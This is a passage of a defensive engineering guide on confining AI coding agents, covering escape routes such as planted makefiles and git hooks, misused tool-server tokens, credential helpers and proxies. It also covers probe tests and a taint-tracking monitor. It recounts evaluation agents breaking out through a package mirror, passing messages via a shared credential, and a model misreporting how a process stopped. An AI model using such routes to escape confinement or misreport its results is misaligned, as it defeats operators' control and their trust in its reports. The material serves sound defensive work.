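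Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol are separate processes, and many hold a token for an outside service. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can confine such a server if the user puts `npx @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime` in front of the command that starts it. This limits which files and network connections the server can use, but it doesn't change what the token permits. If a server for a code host holds a token that can merge changes, the agent can still request a merge, and the server cannot detect whether a prompt injection led to the request.

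The token should therefore cover only what the agent's task needs. The server should also check each request's arguments, for example by accepting only one repository, and get the user's approval for operations that affect other people. If the server runs on someone else's machine, a narrow token may be the only limit the engineer controls.

Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant, had a fault of this kind. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026), a gateway between the assistant and its tools accepted unvalidated requests that came from planted text, and the tools then ran with the user's Docker rights. Docker fixed the fault in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 in November 2025.

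### Files that programs on the host later run

A sandboxed agent can get commands run outside the sandbox by writing them into a file that is used later. Suppose the agent edits the makefile from inside the sandbox, and the developer later runs `make test` in an ordinary terminal. The new recipe then runs with the developer's full access, although no process left the sandbox. Editors and Git integrations can trigger the same problem without the developer starting the program, because they often read project files automatically and some of those files name programs to run.

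*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, a trusted program outside the sandbox ran, loaded or accepted something the agent had written.

The missing control was a policy for the programs that read the agent's files. Cursor's developers patched two of the faults, which involved hooks and Git data, in version 3.0.0. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it stands to gain if the problem seems large. The vendors' patches are independent evidence that at least some of the faults were real.

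As a general fix, Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval when an agent creates or changes files that trigger programs on the host, and running those programs under the agent's own policy where possible. They also recommend recording which files the agent wrote. The protected-file lists in Codex and Claude Code partly meet the first recommendation, but a new editor extension may treat a file outside those lists as instructions.

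A virtual machine that shares the developer's files leaves this route open. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM. Docker described what this protects in August 2026, and @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる* summarises that account in Japanese. By default, the sandbox's workspace is the live directory on the host, so the developer's own programs can run Git hooks and makefile targets that the agent writes there. A changed hook does not appear in `git diff`, so a developer who reviews only the source code changes would miss it.

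Docker's remedy is the `--clone` option, which gives the agent its own copy of the repository. The developer can fetch the agent's commits from that copy. Git does not transfer hooks or local settings when it fetches. It does transfer a changed makefile if the agent committed it, so someone has to review the makefile before running it outside a sandbox.

The fetch runs on the host, so it needs care too. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes a fault in which some of Docker's Git commands on the host applied repository settings that can name a program to run. Code in a sandbox that shared the live workspace could have changed those settings earlier. Docker fixed the fault in version 0.50.0. A team that moves from a shared workspace to clones should still inspect the old repository's hooks and settings first, since the agent may have changed them.

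Docker warns about another shared directory, the skills store, which holds reusable instructions for agents. Supported agents can normally write to it, so a skill that an agent changes in one sandbox becomes input for the next sandbox that reads it. Docker treats all sandboxes that share the store as one trust boundary. When creating a sandbox for unfamiliar code, the user should turn off the store for that sandbox.

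### Credential helpers and stored keys

Git can get passwords from a credential helper, a program that often retrieves them from a keychain or a background service. When git-remote-https needs a password for the code host during `make test`, git may run the helper inside the process tree, but the service that supplies the password runs outside it. The test script can start the same helper and get the same password.

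A script can turn git's credential helper back on after it has been disabled in git's settings, so the sandbox has to block the keychain or service behind the helper. If the tests fetch only public data, they need no password. Otherwise the operator can supply a short-lived token that allows reading one repository, or have a proxy add the token to requests.

An SSH agent holds private keys and signs login requests with them, so a process can log in to a server without ever receiving the key. Docker Sandboxes passes the SSH agent's socket into the microVM so that tasks such as `git push` work. According to @IT, Docker acknowledges that code in the sandbox can use the keys while it runs but cannot extract them. Docker relies on network policy to limit where the keys can be used, since SSH connections work only if a rule allows the server's address and port. If the rules allow the team's code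 host, a hostile test script can still push to any repository there that the key can write to.

The sandbox for `make test` does not need that socket, because the sample data arrives over HTTPS. If a task does need SSH, a separate key with access to one repository limits the damage. OpenSSH can also ask the user to confirm each use of a key, but frequent prompts will cause the same approval fatigue as command prompts.

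A proxy that adds secrets to requests must also check where those requests go. CVE-2026-136998, a vulnerability in Docker Sandboxes, could make the proxy on the host send a developer's API key to a server the developer had never approved. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker recorded the approved destinations for an agent kit, a package of settings for an agent, but had no control that checked them again on later runs.

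Version 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026, enforces the approved destinations, according to PCQuest. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered approvals applies here because an update to a kit could change the destination after the developer had approved it. The logs would have been little help because they did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request. A proxy that holds secrets should log which secret it used and where it sent the secret, but not the secret's value.

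### Network proxies, name servers and package mirrors

A network proxy can reach servers that the process tree cannot, so what the tree can reach through the proxy depends on how well the proxy checks each request. Claude Code's built-in proxy uses the hostname that the program supplies to decide whether to allow a connection, and it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore reach a server that is not on the allowed list. It advises users who need a firmer limit to supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, and to install that proxy's certificate in the sandbox.

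Name lookups need the same policy. A program usually asks a name server to turn a hostname into an address, and the lookup can carry data to whoever runs the name server for that domain. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records a fault in how Docker Sandboxes handled lookups before version 0.33.0, and stack.watch attributes it to a list of allowed destinations that did not cover them. The remedy is to answer lookups only for permitted names, or to let the proxy do them after it has checked the destination.

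GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service gains access to everything that service can reach. A package mirror, for example, keeps copies of software packages on an internal server so that builds don't have to contact public registries directly. This reduces the build's access, but the mirror still needs an internet connection to fetch new packages.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet through a package mirror and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, its network controls had blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, but the mirror, which ran the package server Artifactory, became the agents' main route to the internet.

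The missing control was an independent limit on what the mirror could do for the agents. After finding an earlier compromise of the mirror, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make on 5 and 6 July. Those repairs did not prevent the agents from using a different, previously unknown fault, starting on 8 July. OpenAI reported the faults to the vendor, JFrog. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15, in which JFrog credits OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities.

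Installing that update is necessary, but another unknown fault could open the same route. A firewall outside the mirror should let the mirror connect only to the package registries it copies, so that an agent that takes control of it cannot use it to reach other sites. An organisation that tests agents for their hacking ability should also copy a fixed set of packages beforehand, so that the mirror needs no live connection during the test.

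The mirror should also be read-only for agents, and each run should have its own credential. Sandboxes that can all write to the same server are not really separate. OpenAI's agents had used their shared credential to leave one another messages on the mirror, without exploiting any fault.

### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary should include every component that acts on the agent's requests, unless the component checks those requests itself. An engineer can start with the process tree, add every component that acts for it without a check, and repeat this for each added component until there are no more to add. The engineer should then treat everything in the set as if the agent controlled it.

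A component meant to keep something from the agent, such as a proxy that holds a token, has to stay outside the sandbox and check requests. Other brokers are often easier to move inside. For example, a Docker daemon has many features that could affect the host, and a policy covering all of them would be hard to write. If the daemon runs inside a disposable virtual machine, most of those features are harmless to the developer.

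The check also has to run in the broker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a Docker Sandboxes fault in which only the guest enforced a shared directory's read-only setting, so the host's file service still accepted writes. The file service should enforce the setting itself. In another case on stack.watch's list, the host's socket relay checked a path and later connected by the same path, which could by then lead to a different socket. The relay should make sure it connects to the socket it checked.

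Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor apply to any broker that checks requests. A proxy that accepts two kinds of request for one repository is small enough to meet them. A package server that runs plugins and supports old login methods probably can't meet them, which is a good reason to put another limit around it.

For `make test` on a developer's machine, the decisions could be:

| Component | Does the test need it? | Decision |
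|---|---|---|
| Docker daemon | No | Hide its socket from the tree |
| SSH agent and keychain | No | Block access to both |
| Network proxy | Yes, to fetch the sample data | Keep it outside and check the host, repository and operation |
| Name server | Only for the data server | Let the proxy do the lookup |
| Runtime's file tools | No, but the agent needs them to edit code | Apply deny rules that cover the tools and the sandbox |
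| Developer's editor and Git | No, but they read the workspace | Give the agent a clone |
| Developer's terminal | No, but the developer may run the makefile there | Review the commits first, or run the tests in the sandbox |

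## Testing the controls and choosing a combination

A settings file shows what an engineer meant to allow. To find out what a descendant process can actually do on a given machine, the engineer has to start one and have it attempt the actions that should be blocked. A probe is a small, harmless program that does this. The one below tries to write an empty marker file outside the workspace and to contact a server that the engineer owns. Both attempts should fail if confinement works.

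### A probe and seven places to start it

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import pathlib, socket, sys, urllib.request

label = sys.argv[1]            # new for every run, such as "make-07"
host = "probe.example.org"     # the tester's own server
log = open("/home/dev/project/probe.log", "a")

def write_marker():
    pathlib.Path(f"/home/dev/probe-{label}").touch(exist_ok=False)

def connect_directly():
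    with socket.create_connection((host, 80), timeout=10) as s:
        s.sendall(f"GET /{label}/direct HTTP/1.0\r\n\r\n".encode())

def connect_by_proxy():
    urllib.request.urlopen(f"http://{host}/{label}/proxy", timeout=10).close()

for action in (write_marker, connect_directly, connect_by_proxy):
    try:
        action()
        result = "succeeded"
    except OSError as error:
        result = f"failed: {error}"
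    print(label, action.__name__, result, file=log, flush=True)
```

The marker goes in the home directory because Codex and Claude Code both let commands write to temporary directories. The log goes in the workspace, where the probe is allowed to write, so a log entry proves that the probe ran.

The script tries to contact the server in two ways. It first connects directly, which fails in Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the host, so this attempt can't test the list of allowed hosts. It then tries the proxy named in the environment, if there is one, which does test that list.

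The server needs a public address, because products often treat local addresses separately. On Linux, for example, Anthropic gives each sandboxed command its own private `localhost`, so the command couldn't reach a listener on the developer's machine even if the list allowed it. The server should answer every request with status 200 and log the path, which contains the run's label.

The tester first runs the probe in an ordinary terminal, where all three attempts must succeed. The agent then starts the probe from seven positions. To test command rules, the tester keeps the sandbox off and sets one rule that forbids `/opt/probe/probe` and others that allow make, python3 and git. To test confinement, the tester removes these rules and turns on a sandbox that covers only shell commands.

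The 14 results below are an illustration derived from how the mechanisms work. They are not measurements.

| Position | What the agent does | Command rules alone | Confinement of shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Submits `/opt/probe/probe direct-01` | Never starts | Runs, attempts fail |
| Compound command | Submits `ls && /opt/probe/probe compound-01` | Never starts | Runs, attempts fail |
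| Build target | Submits `make probe` | Runs, attempts succeed | Runs, attempts fail |
| Interpreter | Submits `python3 start_probe.py` | Runs, attempts succeed | Runs, attempts fail |
| Background, parent gone | Submits `python3 orphan.py` | Runs, attempts succeed | Runs, attempts fail |
| Repository hook | Submits `git hook run pre-commit` | Runs, attempts succeed | Runs, attempts fail |
| Tool server | Calls a tool whose server starts the probe | Runs, attempts succeed | Runs, attempts succeed |

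The rule stops the probe only where the submitted text contains the probe's path. Under confinement, the first six positions are equivalent because each process inherits its limits from the one that started it. The tool server is different because the runtime starts it outside the sandbox. If the whole agent ran inside a container or virtual machine, a local tool server would run inside it too, and the probe should fail from that position as well.

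The orphan and hook positions need some care. In `orphan.py`, a helper process starts the probe after a short delay and exits at once. The main script waits, because some sandboxes would kill everything left inside them if it also exited, and the probe might die before it tried anything. The tester has to install the hook script beforehand from outside the sandbox. An ordinary `git commit` is a poor trigger in Codex, where `.git` is read-only and git may stop before it reaches the hook.

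To find out how much a per-launch check covers, the tester forbids the probe in the launch policy and notes which of the same positions still start it. To test access based on identity, the tester can allow one compiled copy of the probe, but not a second, to reach the probe's server. A Python script wouldn't work for this test because the kernel would record both copies as python3.

### Recording what ran

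The probe's log, the marker file and the server's log show what the probe achieved, but not which processes led to it. For that, the tester needs a record from the kernel. On Linux, this command makes the audit system log every program launch by 64-bit programs:

```bash
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -S execveat -k agent-exec
```

A useful log record holds the time, the process number, the parent's number, the program file and the arguments. It also needs the process's start time, because the kernel reuses process numbers. Arguments can contain passwords, so the agent shouldn't be able to read the log. *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, by joe-b-security, also recommends logging the policy in force, the outcome and the reason for any refusal, with secrets removed.

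The model's own account of a test is weak evidence. joe-b-security ran a small agent on a Mac with a two-second limit on processor time and gave it an endless loop to run. The kernel killed the process with signal 24, which indicates that this limit was exceeded. The model reported that a 30-second timeout had stopped the process, although a timeout would have given exit code 124.

A good target for these tests can be hard to choose. In another of them, a Python script tried to open `/etc/master.passwd`, and the sandbox refused. The command check could not detect the attempt because the command text was only `python3 dump.py`, which doesn't name the file. But on a standard Mac only root can read that file, so the script would have failed without the sandbox too. joe-b-security reports the error EPERM, which suggests that the sandbox blocked the script, since ordinary file permissions usually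 give EACCES. A file that the user can normally read would have been a better target.

### Agent-Warden

A list of launches doesn't connect the agent with a program that later reads a file the agent wrote. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux monitor that traces these connections. The monitor uses eBPF to observe fork, exec and exit, along with reads, writes and renames of regular files. For file operations, it waits for the kernel's result, so a failed operation creates no link.

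Each process and file either carries a mark or doesn't. The agent's first process starts with one, and four rules spread it:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark through exec.
- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked.

The mark belongs to the file's inode, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file. For each event, let C be a matrix with a single 1, in row i and column j if influence passes from i to j. The update is then:

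τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. An event can therefore add at most one mark, and none of these events removes a mark. In practice, the monitor changes a single stored value and sends the link to an ordinary program, which assembles the graph later.

Cui and colleagues built two versions. One keeps process marks in a table indexed by process number and has to delete old entries itself. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so the mark disappears when that record does.

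In the main test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated script on the host later started `cat`, which read the file. The host script then wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from applications, recorded the agent's part but nothing the host script did. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each version on each of two machines. Cui and colleagues designed this workload in advance, so the result shows that the monitor handles one scenario reliably. The test did not measure how often the monitor misses links or reports false ones in ordinary development.

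Both versions caused little slowdown. On an x86 machine, the table version slowed a workload that repeated a cycle of launches and file operations 1,000 times by an average of 0.2%, and the other version slowed it by 1.1%. The variation between rounds was larger than either figure. On a slower ARM machine, each version added 3.5% to the running time.

False links are likely because a marked program passes its mark to its parent when it exits. If a developer reads one of the agent's files with `cat`, the developer's shell becomes marked when `cat` exits, and every program the shell starts afterwards is marked too. The monitor also doesn't follow memory-mapped files, io_uring, pipes, Unix sockets, shared memory or network connections, and it can lose the marks on files when the machine runs short of memory or restarts.

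In the probe test, Agent-Warden would miss the marker file even if the probe created it, because the file is empty and Agent-Warden records a write only when it transfers data. A tester can get the file into the graph by having the probe write a few bytes to it. Agent-Warden also would not record the connection or a write that the sandbox refused. It blocks nothing, and Cui and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, so it is a tool for reconstructing a run afterwards, alongside a log of refusals.

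### Testing rules and reading denial logs

`codex execpolicy check` reports the decision for a command without running it. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists it as experimental. The tester has to give it every rules file that a real session would load. Codex reads rules from the user's directory, trusted projects and an organisation's shared configuration, so checking only `default.rules` can miss a stricter or looser rule. An "allow" result is worth reviewing because the command would run outside the sandbox.

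`codex sandbox` tests the sandbox itself by running a command under Codex's limits without involving the model. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools*, the command runs exactly as it would in an agent session. On macOS, `--log-denials` also prints each action the sandbox refuses. Running it directly is the quickest way to try a new policy, but it skips approvals, allow rules and retries. The test is worth repeating through the agent, because a fault in Codex's early zsh feature let one route run commands without the sandbox.

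Claude Code users can only test the sandbox through the agent, because a command typed at the `!` prompt usually runs outside it. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a `touch` command on a file in the home directory, and declining if Claude offers to retry it without the sandbox.

A denial log helps a tester tell whether the sandbox blocked a probe or the probe failed for another reason. In OpenShell, `openshell logs <name> --source sandbox` lists refused requests, and each blocked web request also returns status 403 with a description of the violation. If the probe's connection failed and no log contains a refusal, the tester should suspect another cause, though not every sandbox logs what it blocks. For example, a connection attempt inside an empty network namespace fails because there is no route, without a refusal being logged.

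### Audit mode and enforce mode

A control in audit mode logs the actions it would have refused but lets them happen, while in enforce mode it refuses them. OpenShell's rules about web requests start in audit mode, and NVIDIA recommends leaving them there until the log shows that the rules match the agent's work, then switching to `enforcement: enforce`. Enforcing the rules too early tends to break the agent's work.

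This advice suits trusted code. If the tests may be hostile, those rules offer no protection while audit mode is on. The operator can instead collect the log from a reviewed version of the project, with no valuable credentials in the sandbox. The run should include rare jobs such as a release build, because enforcement will later block any request that never appeared in the log.

Audit mode can also mislead a tester because it applies only to the rules about requests. OpenShell still refuses any destination or program that isn't on the list, so a probe that contacts an unlisted server fails in both audit and enforce mode. To tell the modes apart, the tester adds the probe's server to the policy, permits only `GET /allowed`, and requests a different path. The request reaches the server in audit mode, while in enforce mode the probe gets a 403 and the server's log stays empty.

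### Signs of a false pass

A test passes falsely if the probe fails for some reason other than the control. This can happen when the intended sandbox or policy was never active. For example, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default if a dependency is missing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* mentions a warning in that case, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex warns at startup when bubblewrap is missing. Nobody reads such a warning on an unattended machine, so the test should fail if the setup log contains one.

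A sandbox can also start with the wrong policy, which is harder to notice. If its default settings file is missing, Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime still starts, and it blocks the network and almost all writing. The probe therefore fails as expected even though the organisation's own policy never loaded. Named permission profiles in Codex have a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the default profile if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting. A tester who selects a profile by name for the test may then be checking limits that ordinary sessions don't have.

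The remedy for both is a second probe that should succeed because it does something only the intended policy permits, such as writing to one extra directory or fetching from one approved host. If it also fails, the result of the first probe means little.

The probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. The server may be down, the name may be misspelt, the marker from an earlier run may still exist, or python3 may be missing from a container. The tester should therefore do the ordinary terminal run both before and after the test, and count a position with no log entry as untested. In a container or virtual machine, the write may succeed only in the guest's own copy of `/home/dev`, which is harmless, so the tester has to look for the marker on the host.

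The third cause is testing a rule only on command text. An `execpolicy` result of "forbidden" for `/opt/probe/probe` does not show whether `make probe` would be blocked. The examples stored with a Codex rule have the same limit, because Codex compares them with the rule's pattern and never runs them.

joe-b-security argues that a sandbox should raise an error whenever it can't enforce a limit someone asked for, since a developer who believes in a missing limit may be worse off than one with no sandbox. Few products do this for every setting. The tests therefore need repeating after each change to the agent, the kernel, the base image or the policy.

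### The controls compared

| Control | Descendants covered | What it can distinguish | What defeats it | Friction and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rules | None | The words of the submitted command | An allowed program that runs other code | Prompts, and rules to revise as commands change |
| Per-launch checks | Those whose launches pass through the check | The program and arguments of each launch | Harm done inside an approved program, or a missed launch | A delay for each launch, and a list of programs to maintain |
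| Identity-based access | All whose requests reach the kernel or proxy that decides | The program, ancestor or security domain making a request | An approved program acting on hostile input, or a mistaken identity | Labels, paths or digests to update, often by an administrator |
| Shared-kernel confinement | All | Files, destinations and system calls, but not programs | A kernel fault, a careless exception, or a broker outside | Some tools fail, and exceptions build up |
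| MicroVM | All processes in the guest | What the host shares with the guest | A fault in the virtual machine software, or a shared file or credential | More memory, slower starts, and images to rebuild |

Only the controls in the last two rows cover every descendant without recognising any program, so one of them should be the base of any combination. The other controls make distinctions that the base can't. Command rules take little effort and catch mistakes, although CARE, the best checker described earlier, still missed about a quarter of dangerous commands. Per-launch checks and identity rules take more work to maintain, depending mostly on how often the set of programs changes.

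### A developer's laptop

On a laptop, a person is present, the project is usually one they trust, and the machine holds their private keys. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends the built-in Bash sandbox for everyday work and rates the effort of setting it up as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. A sensible order is:

1. Turn on the sandbox, require it at startup and disable retries outside it. This covers every descendant of every shell command, so it removes the most risk for the least work.
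2. Deny access to private keys and other credentials, which the default settings leave readable.
3. Allow the few hosts that the project needs.
4. Add a prompt for `git push` and rules against common mistakes. With the sandbox in place, these can be few enough that the developer still reads them.
5. If the agent uses local tool servers or hooks, put the whole agent inside a boundary, because the seventh probe would otherwise succeed.

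In Codex, a named profile can hold the file restrictions from the second step:

```toml
default_permissions = "laptop"

[permissions.laptop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.laptop.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.laptop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

Extending `:workspace` keeps Codex's standard protections, including the read-only `.codex` directory.

The last step in Claude Code is to run `srt claude`, which starts the agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview. On Linux, the runtime lists the files it protects only at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository that the agent clones later. The developer should therefore review new repositories before using them outside the sandbox. Per-launch checks and identity rules are rarely worth the trouble on a laptop, where the developer installs and builds new programs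 all the time.

### A build server

A build server has nobody to answer prompts and may build code from strangers' pull requests, so the first control to choose is the outer boundary. Each job should run in a fresh container or virtual machine, which the server deletes afterwards so that nothing the job leaves behind can affect the next one. If outsiders can submit code, the boundary should be a virtual machine.

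The next step is to remove what a hostile build could steal or misuse. The server downloads dependencies before the agent starts, keeps publishing credentials in a separate job, and either blocks the build's network access or limits it to a short list of hosts.

The next layer is an inner sandbox around the agent's commands. It can keep the test script from reading the key that the agent uses to call its model, which is still in the job. The inner sandbox often fails to start inside an ordinary container, so the probe should run in that container before anyone relies on the sandbox. With no person present, the agent should also run without approval requests. For jobs that only review code, OpenAI gives the combination `--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never`.

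Launch records come next, and per-launch checks last. After a few weeks, the records show which programs normal builds start, and the team can block the few programs that should never appear, such as deployment tools. Identity rules are also more practical on a build server than on a laptop, because the compilers and other tools come from a fixed image and their digests change only when someone rebuilds it.

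### A hosted service

A company that runs agents for its customers has to assume that some customers will submit hostile code. The first layer of defense is a separate microVM for each customer or session, because code that escapes from one customer's environment would put the others at risk. joe-b-security also recommends a microVM, such as Firecracker, for agents that run untrusted users' code.

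Network limits and credentials come second, and both belong in a proxy outside the guest. Services on Kubernetes need an extra check because OpenShell relies on Kubernetes network policies to block direct connections. NVIDIA warns that these policies work only if the cluster's network plugin enforces them, and a cluster can accept a policy without enforcing it. If the probe can connect directly, the policy is not being enforced. The probe's attempt through the proxy does not test this.

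Confinement inside the guest separates the agent from the commands it runs and limits the damage from a prompt injection that doesn't attack the kernel. On Kubernetes, OpenShell can also map root in a container to an ordinary user on the node. This mapping is off by default and needs Kubernetes 1.33 or later, and NVIDIA hasn't verified that it works with GPUs.

If the service supplies a fixed set of tools, it can then add program-based network rules. These come later because the list of destinations has to be safe without them. The service should send its logs out of the guest as it writes them, so that an attacker can't erase them later.

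Unlike the laptop and the build server, a hosted service also needs a test of the separation between customers. The tester opens two accounts, starts the listener and places a readable file in one, and runs the probe from the other. Both accounts should have the same policy as real customers' accounts, because a test under a special policy wouldn't show whether real customers are separated.
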